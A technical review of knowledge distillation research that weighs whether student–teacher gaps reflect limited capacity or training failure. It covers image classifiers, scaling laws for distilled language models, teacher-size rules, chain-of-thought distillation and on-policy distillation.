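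Two further results are hard to explain by capacity. Making students deeper than the individual networks in their teacher improved agreement with the teacher by at most 3 percentage points. Students also agreed more often with teachers that combined more networks, perhaps because averaging smooths out the quirks of individual networks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with a single ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5 percent of test images and with a group of five on 88.4 percent, although the group has five times as many parameters.

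These experiments show that a training failure alone can cause as much disagreement between student and teacher as researchers had blamed on capacity. A student much smaller than its teacher may have both a training failure and too little capacity.

Longer training can also close gaps in accuracy. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher and student the same distorted version of each image and trained for far longer than usual. The student, a ResNet-50, eventually became as accurate as its teacher, a much larger ResNet-152 of double width, on every dataset they tried. The student was therefore large enough to reach that accuracy, though the two networks could still give different answers for individual images.

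Better accuracy doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the teacher either. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares real teachers with a random control teacher whose outputs carry no useful information. In one set of experiments with a ResNet-50, the students trained with the random teacher did best on test images. Soft targets can apparently help just by discouraging overconfidence.

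### Student size and the input layer

A recent experiment seemed to isolate the effect of student size. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled ResNets into a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million. In the first version of the results, presented in Yaşar's *KD Capacity Gap · Interactive Explorer* (2026), the larger student gained more even when both students trailed their teachers by almost the same margin (0.57 and 0.56 points).

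In that version, the training settings were chosen by their results on the test images. When Yaşar corrected this and repeated the experiment with five seeds, the effect shrank and the gaps were no longer equal.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's lead, in points | Gain from matching outputs | Gain from matching internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 0.44 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
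| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 0.50 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | 0.32 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-34 | 0.33 | +0.06 | +0.21 |

Yaşar points out that the larger student gained about as much from the ResNet-50 as from the ResNet-101, which has almost twice as many parameters but the same accuracy. This suggests that the student's size matters more than the teacher's, but the experiment provides little evidence about capacity. None of the eight gains is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With feature matching, the larger student's gains exceed the smaller one's by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, or about nine test images in 10,000. Judging by the spread between seeds, that difference is smaller than its standard error.

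Changing the first layers raised accuracy far more than distillation, whose largest gain was 0.21 points. ResNets normally begin by shrinking the image, which suits ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels but reduces a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 × 32 pixels to a grid of 8 × 8 before the main layers. When Yaşar removed this step, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 87.7 to 94.9 percent and the ResNet-50's from 89.9 to 95.4 percent.

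The new first layer has fewer weights than the old one, 1,728 instead of 9,408 if both have the usual 64 filters, but the next layers work on sixteen times as many positions. Parameter counts alone don't show this, and someone who saw the original ResNet-18 stuck below 88 percent might have concluded that 11 million parameters were too few for the task.

### Separating a capacity shortfall from a training failure

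If the same architecture does better after a change in its training, the difference was excess. The table applies this test to several poor results from the experiments above.

| Student and task | Poor result | Better result, same architecture | Excess in the poor result, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, speech | 23.1% error, labels only | 21.6%, with a teacher | At least 1.5 |
| ResNet with 0.17 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 8.0%, largest teacher | 7.5%, same teacher stopped early | At least 0.5 |
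| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 27.4%, direct distillation | 26.5%, with an assistant | At least 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.95%, ResNet-50 teacher | 27.0%, same type of teacher, rescaled scores | At least 3.9 |

These minimums ignore sampling error, which matters most for the smaller differences. The ResNet-18 figures come from two studies with different training procedures, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the architecture determines the floor. In all four cases, it is unknown how much of the remaining error is due to the floor.

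Some recent papers still treat the capacity gap as evidence of limited capacity. Hara and Hino, for example, cite Cho and Hariharan's results to support the existence of a regime where the student's size is the limit. *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) instead calls the gap a problem of "representation compatibility" and says that a teacher's structure may exceed the student's "optimization and representation capabilities". It does not settle which of the two is responsible.

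One diagnostic is to vary the sizes of student and teacher together, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* does for language models. If capacity is the problem, weaker teachers should be better for the smallest students, and this advantage should shrink as the students grow. But larger networks are often easier to train, so a training failure could produce the same pattern.

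A stronger test would measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on the training images, and include a student with the teacher's own architecture. If that student matches the teacher almost perfectly and smaller ones trained the same way don't, a lack of capacity becomes a plausible explanation, and more so if the smaller students still fail with other seeds, other starting weights and much longer training. Yoon's experiments with attention layers of known rank came close to this design. The test can't work on CIFAR-100 with standard training, because even the identical student fails to match its teacher. Handwritten digits would be more suitable. Stanton and colleagues' identical student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images of digits, but they did not repeat that experiment with smaller students.

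## Scaling laws for distilled language models

Experiments on image classification usually compare only a few teachers and students, so it's hard to see how an effect depends on model size. Language models allow broader comparisons because their loss falls smoothly as they get larger and train on more text. A scaling law is a formula for this relationship. Researchers fit it to many training runs and use it to predict the loss of other runs.

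For supervised training, in which a model learns from ordinary text without a teacher, Busbridge and colleagues use the law

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L is the cross-entropy on new text in nats per token, N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted values are E = 1.220, A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452.

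As D increases, B/D^β shrinks towards zero, but A/N^α stays the same. However much text a model of size N trains on, its loss stays above

L(N, ∞) = E + (A/N^α)^γ.

This limit is 2.378 for a model with 198 million parameters, 2.079 for one billion and 1.782 for ten billion. The billion-parameter model needs only about 19 billion tokens to get below 2.378, the limit for the 198-million-parameter model.

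The formula estimates the floor for each size, but the true floor could be lower. The estimate is extrapolated from one way of training, which may miss better settings of the parameters every time.

### Three sets of experiments

Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web text. They used pure distillation, in which the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities and never from the true next token. Students and teachers trained on different parts of the collection. There were three protocols:

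1. Six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each with about 20 training tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes. Most of these students had one of four compute budgets, so larger students saw fewer tokens.
2. Students of four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, always trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their teachers also had one of four compute budgets, but divided them differently between size and training data.
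3. Ten teachers with about 20 tokens per parameter taught students of five sizes, each with at least four different amounts of data.

The second protocol separates a teacher's size from its quality, since a small teacher trained for a long time can have the same loss as a large one trained briefly. Teachers with the same loss produced about equally good students, regardless of the teacher's size. The law for distilled students therefore includes the teacher's loss but not the teacher's size.

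### The law for distilled students

For a student with N_S parameters and D_S tokens, and a teacher with loss L_T, the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′.

Everything after the first L_T is the gap between student and teacher, which is a product of three factors:

- L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match.
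- The factor in square brackets compares the teacher's loss with L̃_S, the loss the student would have reached by supervised training on the same number of tokens. It is close to zero when the teacher is weak compared with the student, and approaches 1 when the teacher is much stronger.
- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens.

The fit to 697 runs gives A′ = 2,243, B′ = 24,181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637, γ′ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090 and d₁ = 1.315. The table uses these values for a student with 198 million parameters.

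| Teacher's loss | Teacher's size, at 20 tokens per parameter | Gap after 128 billion tokens | Student's loss after 128 billion tokens | Student's loss with unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.6 billion | 0.031 | 2.531 | 2.508 |
| 2.20 | 2.4 billion | 0.252 | 2.452 | 2.376 |
| 1.94 | 12 billion | 0.536 | 2.476 | 2.430 |
| No teacher | – | – | 2.484 | 2.378 |

A stronger teacher helps the student as long as the teacher's loss falls by more than the gap between student and teacher grows. Between the first teacher and the second, the teacher's loss falls by 0.30 and the gap grows by 0.22, so the student improves. Between the second and the third, the loss falls by 0.26 and the gap grows by 0.28, so the student gets worse. After 128 billion tokens, the student does best with a teacher whose loss is about 2.22.

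The law's predictions are typically within 1 percent of the measured loss, or about 0.02 here, so the small differences in the table are uncertain. But the rise in the student's loss doesn't depend on the formula, because Busbridge and colleagues observed it directly in the third set of experiments. In the same experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew steadily as teachers improved.

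### Why a stronger teacher can hurt

In the formula, L̃_S is what Busbridge and colleagues call the student's "learning capacity", which covers both what the student can represent and how well training can optimise it. A capacity gap in this sense doesn't imply a capacity shortfall. The student in the table reaches 2.452 with one teacher, so its size can't be the reason it only reaches 2.476 with another.

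Their appendix reproduces the effect in two simpler settings. The first is kernel regression, where teacher and student build a function by adding up basis functions multiplied by coefficients. The teacher has the first m basis functions and the student has the first n. The overall size of the coefficients, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is also limited. Both learners have unlimited data and find the exact optimum.

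For example, suppose the target has coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1), the student has two basis functions, and the limit is √2 for both teacher and student. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the target's coefficients.

| Teacher's basis functions | Teacher's coefficients | Teacher's error | Student's coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
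| 3 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.82, 0.82 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.17 |

The teacher has to reduce its first two coefficients to make room for the third and fourth. The student copies the reduced coefficients, but it lacks the basis functions that made the reduction worthwhile. The student can always represent (1, 1) and would find it by training directly on the target. Its floor therefore stays at 2, and the stronger teacher only adds excess. This result depends on the limit on the coefficients. Without it, the teacher's first two coefficients would stay at 1, and so would the student's.

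The second setting is an artificial task for small networks with two hidden layers. The input is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the pointer selects a 0, the answer is the position of that 0. Otherwise the network has to find another number with the same value and give its position. In the list 1 1 2 0 1 2 0 0, with the pointer on the sixth number, the answer is position three, where the other 2 is.

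A student with 256 units per layer improved as its teacher got wider, up to a point, and then got worse. The same thing happened when the teacher's width stayed at 512 and its training data increased, so the teacher's size can't be the whole explanation. Busbridge and colleagues found that the effect appears only if some cases are easy for the student and others hard. Much smaller students learned little from any teacher, but we can't tell from these runs whether they couldn't represent the task or only failed to learn it.

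### The same floor with or without a teacher

With enough data or compute, supervised training matches or beats distillation. In the last column of the table, the student reaches a loss of 2.376 with the best of the three teachers and 2.378 with supervised training, a difference within the law's error. With the other two teachers, its loss stays well above that level even with unlimited tokens. The formula's shape doesn't guarantee that the limits for distillation and supervised training agree, since other coefficients would have made them differ. Busbridge and colleagues found that they agree for students from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, given the best teacher for each size.

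Both methods have the same floor by definition. The experiments provide evidence that, in this setting, ordinary supervised training approaches that floor without a teacher. Distillation gets the student closer to it with fewer tokens. After 128 billion tokens, the supervised model is 0.106 above the floor, and distilling from the best teacher reduces that gap by about 0.03.

If both methods missed the same better solutions, though, their limits would still agree, so the experiments can't show exactly where the floor is.

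The result also depends on having enough text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time. Their best supervised model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57. They estimated from larger models trained on the same text that an infinitely large one would reach only 3.43.

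Averaging the predictions of eight 300-million-parameter models gave a loss of 3.32. This ensemble generated new text, and a single 300-million-parameter student trained on a mixture of real and generated text reached 3.36. At least 0.21 of the supervised model's loss was therefore excess. The supervised model had so little text to train on that its loss was far above the lowest it could reach, and distillation closed much of that gap.

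### When distillation saves compute

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token, and running it takes about 2. If N_T is the teacher's size and D_T its number of training tokens, distilling one student costs roughly

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

operations, for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula and compare cases in which the last two costs do or don't count.

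Suppose a developer uses an existing 5-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 100 billion tokens, to distil a one-billion-parameter student on another 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations and running the teacher takes 10²¹. According to the two laws, the student reaches a loss of 2.210, compared with 2.240 for supervised training on 100 billion tokens. But the same total compute would be enough for supervised training on 267 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.188. If the teacher's probabilities were already stored from an earlier project, distillation would be the better choice.

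In general, distillation is more efficient than supervised training only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only up to a budget that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, supervised training gives a lower loss at all but the largest budgets, where the two methods' losses converge.

The best teacher also depends on what the developer's compute budget has to cover. If it covers running the teacher but not training it, a fairly small teacher trained for an unusually long time is best. If it covers training the teacher, but the teacher's outputs can be stored and reused, the best teacher is the one that reaches the desired loss with the least training compute.

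Supervised training becomes more efficient as a student approaches its floor. Busbridge and colleagues therefore suggest starting with distillation and switching to supervised training later, but they didn't test this. In image classification, Cho and Hariharan had already improved a student by stopping distillation partway through training.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, a student could reach a lower loss than its teacher if it was larger than the teacher and had enough compute. This is consistent with a fixed floor on the loss for each model size, because a larger student has a lower floor than its teacher. With even more training tokens, the student's loss rose again towards the teacher's. A larger student can represent the teacher's function, so with enough examples it copies the teacher's mistakes too. The paper doesn't explain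 why the student does better than the teacher before that point. The fitted law can't describe this result either, because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher.

A student can even outperform a teacher of the same size. Kim and colleagues generated text with a 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model with the same architecture on that text and the original data. The student's loss was about 3.43, well below the 3.57 of their best supervised model of that size. This was possible because the teacher hadn't reached the lowest loss that their shared architecture allows.

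### Choosing the size of the teacher

An earlier rule uses only the teacher's size. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) distilled models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with teachers of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They made each student by pruning its teacher, which means removing the least important parts to reach the desired size. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times as large as the student, and a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.9957).

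The fit looks more precise than the experiments justify. They used only four sizes of GPT-2 and six of Pythia, so the best teacher tested may be far from the best possible one. Each student also started from its teacher's weights, so changing the teacher changed the student's starting point. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues pruned and distilled Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters into students of 3 billion. The smaller teacher's student scored 28.5 percent on the MMLU exam and the larger teacher's student scored 26.8, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The difference was clearer on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where the smaller teacher's student scored 22.5 and the larger teacher's scored 18.9.

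Busbridge and colleagues treat the straight line as a special case in which all teachers have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. A teacher's size then determines its loss, so a rule about size can replace a rule about loss. But the factor of 2.5 doesn't hold in their setting. For the student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion tokens, the best teacher under their law has about 2.1 billion parameters, eleven times the student's size. A teacher 2.5 times the student's size would produce a student with a loss of about 2.56, worse than supervised training.

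Other researchers have tried to remove the capacity gap instead of choosing a teacher that avoids it. In *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned the student into a mixture-of-experts model with four experts per layer, which adds parameters but almost no computation. They tested it with two teachers, a smaller and a larger version of BERT. The table gives the four-layer students' average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

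| Method | Smaller teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| With a teacher assistant | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| With extra experts | 83.9 | 84.2 |

With the extra experts, the larger teacher produces the better student, but the experts also increase the student's capacity, so this result doesn't show that distillation can overcome a shortage of capacity. Using the assistant achieves most of the same gain with the larger teacher and leaves the student's architecture unchanged. The student therefore already had the capacity to recover at least 0.8 points of the shortfall in direct distillation. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the gap, but it shows only that an upper bound on the student's error can rise with a larger teacher, not that the error itself does.

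### Later tests and limits of the law

The closest later test is *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), which used a different text collection, FineWeb-Edu. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Most of their students had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens, learning from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true next tokens.

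On new text from the same collection, their results support Busbridge and colleagues. When the students relied mainly on the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's loss predicted the students' improvement, whatever the teacher's size. Students improved slightly less with very strong teachers. As the largest teacher's training grew from 80 to 300 billion tokens, the student's improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 4.3 to 4.0 percent. An improvement of 4.3 percent is only about 0.044 nats of loss.

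On text from other sources and on fifteen benchmarks, the teacher's loss was a poor predictor of how much the student improved. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3 percent, while the largest, which had a much lower loss, raised it by 2.8 percent. These are relative gains on a baseline of about 40 percent, so the difference is only about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the best of six mixing ratios separately for each kind of test, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

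Other recent experiments suggest that a teacher's loss or size isn't enough to predict how well its student will do. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a Pythia teacher of 2.8 billion parameters with one of 6.9 billion mostly didn't help the students, perhaps because the larger teacher's internal vectors were twice as long as the students'. For on-policy distillation, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's test score predicts the student's results better than its size does, though among teachers with the same score, smaller ones produced better students.

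Busbridge and colleagues' law covers only students that learn from a teacher's full probabilities on existing text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the law's scope in the same way. It is uncertain whether the law also applies to students that train on text written by the teacher, as many recent students do. All the training runs used to derive the law drew on a single collection of English web text, and the longest runs had to repeat some of it.

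The law also predicts loss, not particular abilities. Scores on simple English tests followed the loss closely, but most of the models did little better than chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) instead fits separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering. In its experiments with students of 270 million and one billion parameters, distillation improved question answering on one benchmark but worsened it on others, and the loss on mathematics and code changed by a few hundredths to a few tenths of a nat. The students trained on no more than 200,000 tokens, so the formulas may not hold for longer training.

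## Distilling reasoning into small language models

A language model with a low average loss can still fail at long mathematics problems, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. To improve a small model's reasoning, developers usually train it on a larger model's chains of thought. Writing out steps gives the student extra computation, which may let even a fairly shallow one follow a long argument.

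In the simplest method, the student trains on the teacher's correct solutions as ordinary text. This works even if the teacher's probabilities are private or the two models split text into tokens differently.

### Short and long reasoning

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether students of different sizes benefit from the same chains of thought. The students were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

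In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones, with second thoughts and changes of approach. The other comparison used teachers with 3 and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Student's parameters | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Small teacher | Large teacher |
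|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or large teachers, and call this the small-model learnability gap. The pattern is clearer for reasoning length than for teacher size, since both 3-billion-parameter students, Qwen and Llama, did slightly better with the larger teacher. Some of the differences depend on very few problems, because a competition with 30 problems counts as much in the average as a test with thousands. Two competition problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student lost with long reasoning.

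The paper attributes the gap mainly to the students' size, but two of its comparisons suggest other causes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with specialised training in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Small models that had only been pretrained had a larger gap than versions also trained to follow instructions. The number of parameters was the same within each comparison, so the difference must come from earlier training.

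As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed one part long reasoning with four parts short. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student then scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long reasoning alone and 43.4 for short. A similar mixture of solutions from large and small teachers gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 for the large teacher alone and 39.4 for the small one. The student's architecture was the same in every case, so its size cannot explain at least 5.6 points of the shortfall with long reasoning.

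### Students that got worse

Li and colleagues compared the trained students with each other, but not with the same models before training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase made that comparison for the Qwen students, using the published data and settings. Most of the students had become worse at mathematics. They had already learned to solve such problems in earlier training, and training on a few thousand new solutions apparently harmed them more than it helped. Much of the learnability gap therefore comes from differences in how much the training harmed the students.

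Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for mixing. The students that trained on mixed data used batches ten times as large, so they made a tenth as many parameter updates. When a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the large teacher's solutions with the same large batches, it did at least as well as with the mixture. Fewer updates may explain much of the apparent benefit, though this check didn't include the smaller students.

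More training might also have reversed the damage. In *Through the Valley* (2025), small models got worse after training on 8,000 long chains of thought, but all of them recovered as the number of examples increased. Larger models recovered faster and more fully. Li and colleagues trained their student models on only 5,383 long solutions, so the differences between sizes may partly reflect how quickly the models recover rather than their capacity.

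Another limitation is that Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of how the solutions are written, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve. A developer choosing a teacher would normally use all of its correct solutions.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore designed a new test from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They selected 15 tasks on which the teachers were on average more than 30 percentage points more accurate than the students. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the other was the same pair of short and long reasoners as before. Each student trained on all of its teacher's correct solutions.

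The researchers looked for signs of a capacity gap on tasks where distillation consistently improved the students. The sign was an advantage for the weaker teacher that shrinks as students grow. It appeared on 8 of 11 such tasks when the two teachers differed in size, but on only 2 of 10 when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning.

The count of eight out of 11 is weaker support for a capacity gap than it may seem, because each result comes from a single training run and about 100 test questions. If a weaker and a stronger teacher were equally good for the smallest student, the weaker one would still look better about half the time. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity-gap pattern was consistent across the seeds.

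The choice of teacher also made little difference on average. Students scored 67.5 percent over all 15 tasks with the smaller teacher and 68.0 percent with the larger one. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restored the old filter, the averages fell to 65.7 and 64.3 percent, so the filter was enough to make the larger teacher look worse.

Teachers that were clearly stronger were usually preferable, mainly because they supplied more training examples. In one task, which requires adding the missing closing brackets to a sequence, the larger teacher solved 90 of the training examples and the smaller one 49, and their students' accuracy differed by 18.5 points on average. When the data was filtered so that both teachers supplied the same 44 problems, the difference shrank to 3.25 points.

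Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, also found little disadvantage from a much larger teacher. They trained a student of 0.5 billion parameters on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using teachers of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Students trained on the hardest problems reached accuracies of 39.4, 42.0 and 42.4 percent, respectively. Those trained on the easiest reached 41.8, 44.0 and 43.2 percent. The largest teacher produced a worse student than the 3 billion parameter teacher only when training used the easiest problems, and the gap was 0.8 points, or about 11 of 1,319 test problems.

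### On-policy distillation

A student that trains on its teacher's solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text:

1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given to each token, given everything before that token.
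3. Each token yₜ receives the score Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ) − log π_S(yₜ), where π_T(yₜ) and π_S(yₜ) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores.
5. The updated student writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

For example, suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is ln 1.6, or +0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61. The average score over the student's possible choices equals minus the reverse KL divergence at that point in the text, so this procedure reduces that divergence without checking whether the final answer is right.

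The teacher can only score text that the student generates. In some versions, it also compares its probabilities for other possible next tokens with the student's, but only at points the student has reached. If the student never produces a certain approach to a problem, it gets little guidance on how to complete that approach.

### One attempt and many attempts

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines how far on-policy distillation can improve small students. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion. In one of three training routes, the students learned from the teacher's non-thinking mode, which answers without a separate reasoning phase. In the other two, they learned from its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering. Both thinking routes began with ordinary training, one on 5,878 short solutions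 from another source and the other on 1,524 of the teacher's own solutions.

The tests were two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), and 200 problems from GSM8K. Each model made 48 attempts at every competition problem and 32 at every GSM8K problem. Here p@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and p@n is the share of problems the model solved at least once. The table gives averages over the three tests.

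| Route and student's parameters | p@1 before | p@1 after | p@n before | p@n after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, 4 billion | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.736 | 0.791 |
| Non-thinking, 1.7 billion | 0.294 | 0.440 | 0.646 | 0.725 |
| Non-thinking, 0.6 billion | 0.048 | 0.328 | 0.512 | 0.593 |
| Thinking, short solutions first, 4 billion | 0.532 | 0.651 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
| Thinking, short solutions first, 1.7 billion | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.664 | 0.628 |
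| Thinking, short solutions first, 0.6 billion | 0.238 | 0.294 | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| Thinking, teacher's solutions first, 4 billion | 0.330 | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.883 |
| Thinking, teacher's solutions first, 1.7 billion | 0.128 | 0.394 | 0.517 | 0.619 |
| Thinking, teacher's solutions first, 0.6 billion | 0.055 | 0.262 | 0.399 | 0.474 |

In all 27 comparisons, across three routes, three sizes and three tests, the student's p@1 after distillation stayed below its p@n before distillation. The researchers call this a ceiling. They also report a second ceiling, the teacher's p@1, which students stayed below by a larger margin when they were smaller. The thinking teacher averaged 0.857 and the non-thinking teacher 0.595.

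Most of the improvement came from problems that the student could already solve sometimes. The 4-billion-parameter student that began with short solutions had solved each of 36 problems at least once but in fewer than half of its attempts. Its average success rate on them rose from 20 to 50 percent. On the 25 problems it had never solved, the rate rose only to 4.6 percent. Across all nine students, previously unsolved problems accounted for at most an eighth of the gain in p@1.

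Comparing a single attempt with the best of 32 or 48 is a weak test of the ceiling. On GSM8K, several students had already solved about 98 percent of the problems at least once, so a later p@1 could hardly exceed that. Changes in p@n are more informative because they show whether the student can solve problems it couldn't before.

For most students, p@n changed by about 0.1 or less, but some improved by 0.2 or more. On AIME 2026, the 4-billion-parameter thinking student that began with short solutions rose from 0.400 to 0.700 (12 problems to 21), and the one that began with the teacher's solutions rose from 0.400 to 0.733. The non-thinking 0.6-billion-parameter student rose from 0.745 to 0.945 on GSM8K, largely because it learned to write its answer down. At the other extreme, the 0.6-billion-parameter thinking student that began with short solutions fell from five AIME problems solved to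 two.

### What an unsolved problem shows

A student may have the capacity to solve a problem even if it has failed 48 times. A student that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 62 percent chance of failing 48 times in a row. Even a success rate of 6 percent is compatible with 48 failures at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

More attempts would reduce this uncertainty but not settle the question of capacity, because all the attempts come from one setting of the student's parameters and another setting might succeed. Training in this study was also short, at 142 steps for thinking students and 212 for the others, with 128 solutions per step. Accuracy on validation problems levelled off early, so more steps of the same kind might not have helped, though other kinds of training might have.

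*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. One teacher was Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It averaged 50.2 percent on seven mathematics tests. The student was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same architecture but has only been through pretraining. Its best average after distillation from this teacher was 30.4 percent. Since this architecture can score 50.2 percent, at least 19.8 points of the student's shortfall were not due to limited capacity. Wang and colleagues nevertheless observed the same apparent ceiling, as the undistilled student gradually caught up with the distilled ones when all of them were given more attempts, up to 1,024.

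Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, checked more carefully whether distillation lets a student solve problems it could not solve before. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from two teachers, which other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to that same student. Distilling from one of these teachers raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9 to 37.1 percent, close to the teacher's 39.3. They then looked for problems that only the distilled students had solved in 256 attempts, gave the original student 768 more attempts at each, and checked solutions by hand. After these checks, they found no problem that only a distilled student had validly solved.

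In total, the original student solved 73 of the 90 problems, and the two distilled students solved 65 and 63. Only the original student received extra attempts, so this gap doesn't prove that distillation made any problem unsolvable. The student's size doesn't explain the ceiling either, since both teachers had the same architecture as the student. On-policy distillation may mostly make a model's existing solutions more frequent.

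Even that is not a general rule, as Tang and Yang (2026) showed with an artificial task in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They made 25 random tables, each giving a digit for every pair of digits. Their students, based on four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, knew 20 of the tables. The students could apply these in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, but could hardly solve problems that combine the results of several branches. Each teacher was a copy of its student with extra training, either on branching problems or on the five missing tables.

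Students distilled from the teachers that could handle branching solved 79 percent of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor their teachers had trained on, compared with 0.7 percent for students whose teachers lacked the skill. Tang and Yang also cite a report by Qwen3's developers, in which on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point didn't.

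The five missing tables were much harder to transfer. Students whose teachers had learned the tables answered only 13 percent of simple questions about them. The tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,660 bits, and teachers the same size as the students had stored them, so storage capacity wasn't the obstacle. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL restored much of the transfer.

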